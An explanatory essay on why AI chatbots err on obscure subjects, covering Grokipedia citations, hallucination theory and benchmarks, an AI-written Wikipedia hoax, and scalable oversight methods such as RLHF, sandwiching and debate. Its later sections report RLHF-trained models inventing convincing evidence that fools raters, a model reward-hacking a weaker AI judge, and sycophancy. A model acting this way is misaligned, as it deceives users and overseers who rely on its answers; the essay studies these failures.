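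beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes later, larger counts reported by The Verge. Grokipedia appeared in over 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 2%, while the English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million, or about 21%. Analysts told The Verge that chatbots often cited Grokipedia on niche or very specific questions, as The Guardian had found. ChatGPT often placed it among the first sources, whereas AI Overviews usually listed it alongside several others.

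Law reports in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* that by March 2026, AI systems had cited Grokipedia 356,200 times and Wikipedia 24.9 million times. Law estimates that Wikipedia gets 1,615 times as many visits from search engines as Grokipedia but only 70 times as many AI citations, so relative to search visits, AI systems cite Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. Both sets of figures come from Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for search marketing, so they aren't independent measurements. An error in Grokipedia can reach many chatbot users while very few people read the page itself and could catch it.

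A chatbot that cites both Wikipedia and Grokipedia may seem to have two sources when it has only one. In *What did Elon change* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis compared almost every Grokipedia article with its Wikipedia equivalent and found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice that their text came from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice also contained copied passages. Both encyclopedias describe the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India as "Commissioned on 1996". Two independent writers could easily give the same correct year, but they are unlikely to make the same grammatical mistake.

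This copying rarely shows in the references. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations led to Wikipedia or its sister sites. They also found that 1,050 citations, out of tens of millions, led to conversations with Grok. In these cases Grok was citing its own earlier output, a practice they call "LLM auto-citogenesis".

Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly. They submit corrections through a form, and Grok decides whether to accept them. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found that this process had stopped, as they report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. According to ThePrint, Grok used to handle most suggestions within minutes, but it had approved or rejected none since about 24 April, and as far as the researchers could tell, no entry had changed in over three months.

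PPC Land reports that one of the waiting suggestions was to mention the June stock market listing of Musk's company SpaceX. Several users had submitted this well-documented fact, so the delay was not caused by a lack of people who knew it. By the end of September, Grok had started checking entries and processing suggestions again, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026).

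In a conversation published by Lawfare, DiResta asked whether Grokipedia's text also enters training data. If it does, other companies' models could retain an error even after Grok corrects it on the site. Those models would repeat the error without citing Grokipedia, so citation counts can't detect it.

The January figures for ChatGPT may be out of date, because the sources it cites can change within weeks. Reddit's share of its citations fell from an average of 3.83% in late July and early August 2026 to 0.52% in mid-August, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). The firm that measured the drop cautioned that a fault in its data collection might partly explain it.

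Grokipedia also has strengths on obscure subjects. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, argues that Wikipedia could learn from it because AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. Grokipedia is therefore a useful source for chatbots answering niche questions, but few people who ask such questions can tell a genuine discovery from a mistake.

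## Does AI make more errors on subjects few people know?

Chatbots can repeat falsehoods from the web, but they can also produce new ones. In most tests, they do so more often on obscure subjects than on popular ones. The gap seems to have narrowed in the best recent models, partly because some now decline to answer where older models would have guessed.

### Facts without a pattern

A language model learns by predicting text, so it does best where the text follows a pattern. It can form the plural of a noun it has rarely met because thousands of other nouns work the same way. Birthdays follow no such pattern, and a person's name, job and home town don't reveal the date, so a model has to memorise it. Albert Einstein's birthday appears many times in training text, but a less famous person's may appear only once, in an obituary, and the model may not retain it. Researchers call facts that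 appear only once or a few times in a model's training text "long-tail facts".

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use their first author, Adam Kalai, as an example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama also each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation.

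Wrong answers about niche subjects tend to look right, because most facts are partly predictable. A model that hasn't learned who governed Goa in 1640 can still infer that the governor had a Portuguese name. If it guesses, it will pick a Portuguese name, and only a reader who knows the list of governors will notice if the name is wrong.

### The single-mention bound

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model, which has learned only to predict text, will make errors of this kind even if all its training text were true. On facts that follow no pattern, its error rate should be at least roughly the share of training statements that give a fact found nowhere else in the training text.

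Single mentions matter because they show how much the text has left out. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only sighting of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. The same reasoning works for birthdays:

1. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are the only one about that person's birthday.
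2. If the text went on, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthday it had not yet given.
3. A base model imitates the text, where people mostly state birthdays and seldom write that they don't know them. So it will state a date for these people too.
4. It has nothing to go on, so it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

The model therefore gets almost 20% of birthdays wrong, even if it memorised every birthday it saw. Real models often fail to memorise something they saw once, which adds to the errors.

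To prove the result, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can do this sorting if the statements it gives more than a certain probability are accepted as true. A model that rarely writes falsehoods must give them little probability, so it would also sort well. A model that sorts badly will therefore write falsehoods, at roughly twice the rate of its sorting errors. No model can sort the true date of an unseen birthday from the 364 false ones, because nothing distinguishes them.

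The exact bound for patternless facts, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ *q* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *q* is the share of single mentions, *w* is the number of possible wrong answers and *N* is the number of training statements. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in its training text. Training pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

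In the birthday example, *q* is 20%. The second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so if *δ* is zero, the model must get at least 18% wrong. With only a million statements, the bound falls to just under 8%, and with 10,000 it drops below zero and is useless. The bound is also useless for true-or-false questions, where *w* is 1 and the second term alone is 2, or 200%.

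The bound depends on strong assumptions. Every option must be equally likely to be correct, and each answer must be independent of the answers to other questions. This roughly fits birthdays, but it fits the governor of Goa less well, because a model that has learned which families held such posts can narrow the choice. Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, including planted claims like those about bixonimania, so the actual error rate should be higher.

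The average error rate also applies only if users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Somebody researching a minor colonial war asks mostly about people the text hardly mentions, so a base model would make errors far more often than average for them.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or the option of answering "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) restates that result and notes that one form of it guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough relative to the number of statements missing from it. So the theory is better at explaining why errors concentrate on rare facts than at predicting how many errors a given model will make.

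It also doesn't show that hallucinations are unavoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers some questions from a fixed list, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would imitate human text poorly, so its *δ* would be large. Developers train base models further to turn them into chatbots, and could also train them at this stage to reply "I don't know" when they lack an answer.

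### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues think that this further training often fails to stop the guessing because developers want high scores on tests that reward it. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one replies "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 10 right. If a correct answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, the guessing model scores 70 and the cautious one 60, although the guessing model has given its users 30 false answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guessing model scores 40 and the cautious one still scores 60.

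When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a wild guess can raise the score. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave some.

They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right can then expect

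*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75% the paper gives 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.

A model can follow such a rule only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which show that its confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before the further training but less closely afterwards. So developers may also have to restore an ability that the training damaged.

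The choice of score can change which model looks better. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factual tests, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of one test's questions correctly, more than the newer GPT-5. But GPT-5 declined to answer more often, and it got 64.3% of the questions it attempted right, a higher share than o3 did.

### Error rates on rare and common subjects

Early studies found a close link between a subject's popularity and AI models' accuracy on it. Kandpal and colleagues measured popularity by counting how often subjects appeared in training text, while the PopQA and FActScore studies used Wikipedia page views. These studies date from 2022 and 2023, so the models they tested are long out of date.

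Page views are still a reasonable measure of rarity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between page views and how well models recognised facts, though for only 78 questions. It also reports that models knew most about places and institutions founded between 1900 and 1950, and less about those founded before 1800 or after 2000.

In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and cars. They divided the subjects of each kind into three groups with a third of the page views each. The 81 most popular rivers, including the Yangtze and the Jordan, formed one group. Another program then split each answer into 25 to 30 statements and checked them against the subject's Wikipedia page.

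| Statements supported by Wikipedia | Most viewed | Middle | Least viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-5, disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-5, cars | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| Llama 3 (8B), rivers | 58% | 42% | 25% |
| Llama 3 (8B), disasters | 72% | 70% | 43% |
| Llama 3 (8B), cars | 53% | 48% | 32% |

Both models did worse on obscure subjects, but GPT-5's scores fell less than the small Llama model's. Part of the drop may come from the checking, because pages on obscure subjects are shorter and more likely to omit a true detail. When Braslavski and colleagues added other Wikipedia pages as evidence, GPT-5's gap on rivers shrank from 24 points to 13. The size of the real gap is still uncertain, because most of the change came from lower scores on popular rivers, where the extra pages seem to have caused errors in the checking program.

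The models wrote almost as much about obscure subjects as about popular ones. GPT-5 made an average of 30 statements about a popular river and 27 about an obscure one. The length of an answer would therefore give a reader little warning that half of it might lack support.

### Stored but out of reach

A model may lack a rare fact, or it may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave the model the original passage up to the fact and had it continue. Then they asked ordinary questions about the fact in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first show and which famous band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

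Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. But when it had to answer immediately, it could recall only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Writing out its reasoning first raised these figures to about 83% and 96%, which cut the gap from 21 points to 12.5.

This counts against the idea that models get rare facts wrong simply because they never learned them, since Gemini had learned most of them. But Wikipedia is a common source of training text and other websites copy it widely, so even its least-viewed pages may have appeared many times in the training data. We can't tell from these results how much a model retains from a parish register that one website transcribed.

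Smaller models have more trouble with rare facts. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines cases where a model gave a wrong answer a probability of at least 95%, and ranks the correct answer among the alternatives by probability. In the small model Mistral-7B, the correct answer typically ranked 6th for common facts and 42nd for rare ones. For about a third of the rare facts, it wasn't in the top 100. The common and rare facts came from different sets of questions, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

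### Has the gap narrowed?

The best evidence that AI makes more errors on subjects few people know comes from Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*. They asked models to list everything they could about a subject, rather than asking about particular facts, and checked the lists against Wikipedia and other web pages. They measured a subject's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia.

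The web pages supported 69% of the statements from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 about the least prominent subjects and 62% of those about the most prominent, a reversal of the usual pattern. However, GPT-5.4's statements covered 34% of the facts in the reference pages for obscure subjects, compared with 47% for prominent ones. DeepSeek V3.2 still followed the usual pattern, with 37% of its statements supported for obscure subjects and 48% for prominent ones.

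GPT-5.4 may have been more selective. The instructions were for models to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject, and to expect only a handful of facts about obscure ones. A direct question about one detail puts more pressure on a model to produce an answer.

The tests used different questions and definitions of rarity, so they can't show how much the gap has narrowed. But GPT-5's accuracy drops less on obscure subjects than that of small models, reasoning helps most with rare facts, and at least one strong model can avoid extra errors by leaving things out. This helps readers, since a missing fact is easier to notice and look up than a false one.

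### How often models decline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built to measure this. The test has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, hard enough that only an expert should know the answers. In one, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, which is 24.8. The models can't search the web, and they are told that declining to answer is better than answering wrongly.

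The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. GPT-5's rate was 81% in November 2025. It got 39% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about half of all questions.

The next table gives shares of all questions, calculated from published scores. The 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version without the questions that had become too easy.

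| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Autumn 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Models have learned many more specialist facts in a year. Artificial Analysis reports that the highest accuracy rose from 39% to 67% by September 2026, apparently still on the original set of questions. But the two recent models in the table behave very differently when they lack an answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also got more than four times as many wrong.

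Whether Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Carbon is more useful depends on whether the user can check the answers. An expert who can spot a bad answer may prefer Fable 5.1 because it gives more good ones. For someone who can't check, Gemini 4 Carbon looks much safer, because about 7% of the answers it commits to are wrong, compared with about 24% for Fable 5.1.

Two models can also describe equally few subjects correctly but differ greatly in how often they give false descriptions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each described 38.8% of subjects correctly. Llama declined more often, so it gave false descriptions in 30% of cases, while Gemma did so in 59%. However, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions in this test, and users may stop asking a chatbot that declines this often. *KGHaluBench* suggests that when a model declines, it should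 at least point to where the user could find the answer.

Newer models don't always decline to answer more often. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without search. The newer model gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

Reasoning can have the same effect. Giordano and Razniewski ran Claude Opus 4.6 with low and high reasoning effort on 500 subjects. With high effort, it returned an empty list for 15 subjects instead of 90 and covered 31% of the reference facts instead of 17%. But the share of its statements that the web pages supported fell from 71% to 54%. Calderon and colleagues are probably right that reasoning recovers rare facts, but longer reasoning may also make a model more likely to state things it can't support.

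### What web search changes

A model that can search the web can look up a rare fact, such as a person's birthday, instead of relying on memory. Models make many errors on the short factual questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) without tools, but they answered almost all of them correctly with search and other tools. Search therefore largely solves the problem for rare facts that a reliable page states clearly.

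But the people who write such a test need to find the answers, so they choose questions that have an answer somewhere, which real questions about niche subjects often don't. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes an experimental system that answers questions about pictures by looking things up in Wikipedia and Wikidata. The system answered 74% of questions correctly when the subject's Wikipedia page had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41% when it had fewer than 100.

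The researchers classified 1,200 of the system's failures by hand. In 26% of them, the subject was missing from the collection it searched. In another 12%, the system didn't find material that was there, and in 8% it found the right material but still gave a wrong answer. The researchers attribute the gap between popular and obscure subjects to missing material, since a different system had nearly the same gap. That is only part of the explanation, because three quarters of the failures had other causes, and both systems may also have had trouble recognising obscure things in a photograph.

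### A fortress that never existed

A model should decline to describe a subject that doesn't exist, because there are no facts to recall. Giordano and Razniewski tested models on 100 invented subjects, such as the Valdora Strait and the Gulf of Varennes. GPT-5.4 made up claims for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. DeepSeek made an average of 45 statements about each subject it described.

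In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Wikipedia editor approved an AI-written article on Amberlihisar, a nonexistent Ottoman fortress in the Turkish city of Trabzon. The article stayed up until editors exposed it that December.

In the copy that Wikipedia keeps in its list of hoaxes, Sultan Mehmed the Conqueror builds the fortress in 1466, a Safavid army from Persia besieges it in 1536, and French officers help to add two bastions in the nineteenth century. A Russian siege fails in the war of 1877–78. The fortress's name comes from a princess with a room full of amber. Like the article on the Bicholim conflict, this one explains why readers may not have heard of its subject, saying that Amberlihisar is less well known than the Topkapi Palace.

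Some passages are odd. In the article, the fortress stands on a hill, but a nearby river fills its moat. A footnote reads "amber also means amber in Turkish". According to the article, how long construction took "is not specified", which reads like a chatbot's reply to a follow-up question.

The 22 references are in English, Turkish and Russian, and most give page numbers. They credit real historians, such as Jane Hathaway and Leslie Peirce, with titles they never published. Searching for the titles would have exposed the hoax, as it did for the Bicholim conflict, but a reader who searched only for the historians' names would have been reassured. One reference was to a real book, the Turkish general Kazım Karabekir's memoir *İstiklal Harbimiz*, so a reader would have had to check whether it contained his supposed lament over the ruined walls.

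This hoax should have been easier to expose than an invented war. According to the article, Amberlihisar overlooks Trabzon, a large modern city, and is open to the public. Anyone who lived there or searched a map could have found that there was no such fortress. But the English article's editors were probably nowhere near Trabzon, and they had little reason to check because the article had a long list of foreign references.

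The case can't show how often AI invents things, and nobody has established whether the name came from a person or the model. But it is an early example of AI removing the work that used to deter hoaxers.

Editors have since become better at recognising AI text. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* describes how Ilyas Lebleu and others noticed unnatural writing in articles, reproduced the style with ChatGPT and compiled its stock phrases. The Amberlihisar article contains several possible examples, such as "a rich and vibrant cultural life", but in January 2023 few people had read enough chatbot prose to recognise it. Searching for such phrases requires no knowledge of Ottoman history, but it finds text that sounds like AI, whether or not it is true, and would miss a false article written in a different style.

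### Subjects nobody can test

Researchers can count a model's errors only if they have the right answers, so they leave out the subjects on which answers are hardest to find. Braslavski and colleagues started with 426,449 rivers in Wikidata. Only 40,914 had an English Wikipedia page, and editors considered all but 17,783 of those pages too short and incomplete. They chose their rivers from those 17,783, about 4% of the total, because they had no evidence for checking statements about the others. The "least viewed" rivers in their results are therefore among the better-documented rivers.

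Other tests have similar filters. Giordano and Razniewski required a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters. Calderon and colleagues dropped a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous or had more than one answer. Jackson and colleagues took their questions from authoritative publications. These rules are sensible for a fair test, but they all remove subjects that few people have written about.

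Even for the subjects that remain, many of a model's statements can be neither confirmed nor refuted. In Giordano and Razniewski's main test, the reference pages supported 67% of GPT-5.4's statements, contradicted 5%, and didn't settle the other 28%. The model's true error rate could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 33%, even if the program that judged the statements made no mistakes. The program agreed with human judges 83% of the time. The researchers collected up to 20 web pages per subject. In a sample, these held only 41% of the information in 200 pages.

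The uncertainty can distort the comparison between rare and common subjects in either direction. If a test counts unconfirmed statements as errors, it makes models look worse on obscure subjects, where true statements are more likely to go unconfirmed. A test that leaves out the most obscure subjects probably makes models look better. The reference can also be wrong. Braslavski and colleagues found that Wikidata gave the length of the Chicago River as 1.6 miles, while Wikipedia gave it as 156.

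The problem is worse in languages with less reference material. Braslavski and colleagues tested their checking program on statements they had translated from English into Chinese. People had already judged 62% of the statements to be supported, but the program accepted only 54%. GPT-5 scored much lower in Chinese than in English on both popular and obscure subjects, and part of that difference may come from the checking.

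When reference answers are scarce, someone who already knows the subject can test the models. Monperrus (2026), a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, tested 29 models on his own biography, which he could check from memory. Several invented nothing, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One academic's life is a tiny sample, and a researcher who publishes a lot has more information about them online than most people do. But an archivist could run a similar test on one village's records, or a retired engineer on a factory that closed decades ago. They would have to keep the answers private, because later models could learn them from a published test.

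## Can people judge AI answers on subjects they do not know?

Monperrus could grade the models' answers because he had asked about his own life. Most people who rate AI answers know much less about the subject they are judging, and developers use their ratings to train models. If the raters can't tell which answers are true, this training can teach a model to write answers that merely look true.

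### How ratings train a model

Developers call the usual method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that can already answer questions:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of such choices.
2. They train another model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score.
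3. They train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

If the reward model gives two answers the scores *A* and *B*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first one is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*B* − *A*))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 90%.

Whether an answer is true affects its score only if raters notice. Suppose a rater checks some of the comparisons and always picks the correct answer in those. In the rest, the rater picks the more polished answer, or chooses at random if both are equally polished.

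| Comparisons the rater can check (invented numbers) | Plain correct answer beats polished wrong one | Its lead in score | Polished correct answer beats polished wrong one | Its lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 2.2 | 95% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 75% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10% | −2.2 | 55% | 0.2 |

Even raters who can check only one comparison in ten slightly reward correctness, because the correct answer wins 55% of the time when both look equally good. But they reward polish far more, and collecting a million more ratings from the same people would only measure this preference more precisely. The people who tried to spot the hoax in pairs of articles tended to suspect the shorter text with fewer links, so a reward model trained on their choices would probably favour long articles with many links.

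### Wrong answers that looked right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), more than most people can read in that time. In the other task, a model wrote a computer program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

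Wen and colleagues knew the right answers because people without a time limit had already answered the questions and written thorough tests for the programs. For the question task, they tried two reward models, one trained on the general preferences of users of a chatbot comparison site and the other on people's judgements of similar questions. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they imitated a hurried rater by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

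| Task and source of the reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' answers more often, but the models were hardly more accurate. In the middle row, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them than on the untrained model's and writing slightly more tests.

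The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. On the passages, the untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and then supported the other, while the trained model argued consistently and made up more convincing evidence. One rater agreed with a wrong answer because of its invented statistics. In programming, one trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set, but its mistake was easier to find.

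When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, it became more accurate and its mistakes misled raters far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results. They reviewed the code and found major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't question the general idea that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

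A post about the critique, *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf* on the forum LessWrong, mentions other possible bugs, including inputs that the code had cut short. The AI model Claude Fable 5 found these possible bugs, and the post's author admits to not having checked them.

Given the critique, the table is a poor guide to how much RLHF misleads people in real products. But training bugs can explain only why the models wrote more persuasive mistakes. The raters still accepted many of those mistakes, even though they could read the passage or run the program.

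### Evidence from newer models

Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed ratings that Anthropic had collected for training. Raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

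Users could notice GPT-4o's flattery without knowing anything about the subject, but few will notice if a model learns to confidently give a wrong date for an obscure treaty.

Developers increasingly replace human raters with AI judges, which are cheaper but can also be misled. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The stronger model's reward was the share of votes that accepted its answer.

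As training went on, the judge accepted more answers, but after a certain point fewer of them were correct. The model was getting a higher reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. This happened faster with an even weaker judge.

Kenton and colleagues could see when accuracy began to fall because the mathematics problems had known answers, which they used to test the model but not to train it. On a subject without known answers, developers would see only the rising reward. They wouldn't know when to stop training, and the version with the highest reward might be less accurate than an earlier one.

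### Sandwiching

Researchers can tell whether raters have been misled only if someone else knows the answers. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts work with a model and experts grade the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the design, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The name comes from the model's position between the two groups. It can help the non-experts, but they do much worse than experts if they simply accept its answers.

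The non-experts can question the model however they like but can't ask the experts. They try to do the task reliably and to have good reasons to think they have succeeded. If the experts then find mistakes, the researchers change the method and try again. In the full design, the non-experts train the model, but in a simpler version they only talk to it.

In the first such experiment, people who answered questions with help from an imperfect model did better than either they or the model did alone, according to *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024). Suppose people get 50% right alone, the model gets 60% and experts get 90%. If assisted people score 60%, they may have just copied the model. If they score 70%, they must have caught some of its mistakes or contributed knowledge it lacked, and they have closed half the gap to the experts.

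*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to software planning. The users want a program but lack the expertise to specify it fully or to judge a technical plan. They answer a model's questions while it drafts the requirements, and the researchers try to bring the result close to what expert supervision would achieve. Unlike experts, these users know what they want the program to do, an advantage that somebody who asks a chatbot about an eighteenth-century skirmish doesn't have.

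Other results are less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which human judges did no better overall with structured help than when they simply consulted the model. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which an AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, so the judges' accuracy fell as the advisers improved.

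The main limitation of sandwiching is that experts check only the answers in the experiment, not the ones people later get by using the same method on subjects without experts. Researchers have to assume that a method that worked on a medical question will also work on a village's tax records.

Non-experts might learn to ask a question several times and distrust the model if its answers differ. This would have exposed DeepSeek's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. But a model that had learned from a dozen books that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster would give the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the question would not reveal the error.

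### Debate

In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side would usually win. The judge would have to follow the dispute but wouldn't need to know the subject.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One subject was supersonic passenger aircraft, and a typical question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. About half the people started with a false general belief about their subject, for example that such aircraft had never existed.

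The judges first chose an answer. They then read a debate in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer and the judges could ask it questions. Accuracy there barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is encouraging, but the effect could be smaller than it looks. The debate group began below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve than the comparison group. Its percentages are consistent with 92 people giving 38 correct answers at the start and 53 at the end. With so few people, the debate group's final score of 58% doesn't show that it did better than guessing, and the final nine-point difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

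Combining several people's judgements worked better. When Carro and colleagues had groups vote and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not raise accuracy further. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements, but they made up only 28% of the total.

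Debate helped AI judges much less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop might be chance. Gemma 3, a small model from Google, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger judges began with high scores because the subjects are obscure to most people but well covered in the text that models learn from. So the experiment can't show how an AI judge would do on a subject as unfamiliar to it as these were to the human judges.

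#### Did the debaters have a text the judge couldn't see?

Carro and colleagues sort earlier debate experiments by whether the debaters could read a document hidden from the judge, as they could in many of them. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser in this setup. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models also helped weaker judges in this setup, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more.

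When there was no hidden text, debate did not reliably help the judge. Another 2024 study, led by Kenton, found that debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A hidden text makes the judge's task easier because a debater can quote the passage that settles the question. The judge starts with almost no information, so even a few accurate quotations help. But a hidden text isn't enough by itself. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns about long stories, and the judges did not do significantly better. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, skilled human debaters helped the judge but GPT-4 debaters did not.

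Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no text that was hidden from the judges, and the human judges still improved. Debate can therefore help without such a text, although the evidence is stronger where debaters had one to quote. On a niche subject such as the silver mine at Kashin, two models with access to Solovyov's history can challenge each other to quote the page. If they argue from memory, a judge who can't read Russian has to choose between two confident accounts.

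Debate also becomes less reliable as the debaters get further ahead of the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses debate to set training rewards, cites work by Engels and colleagues on four kinds of contest between a stronger AI and a weaker overseer. At a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen AI grew stronger. A dishonest debater may also make an argument so long and complicated that neither the judge nor the opponent can find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a modified form of debate in 2025 to reduce this problem.

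### AI critics

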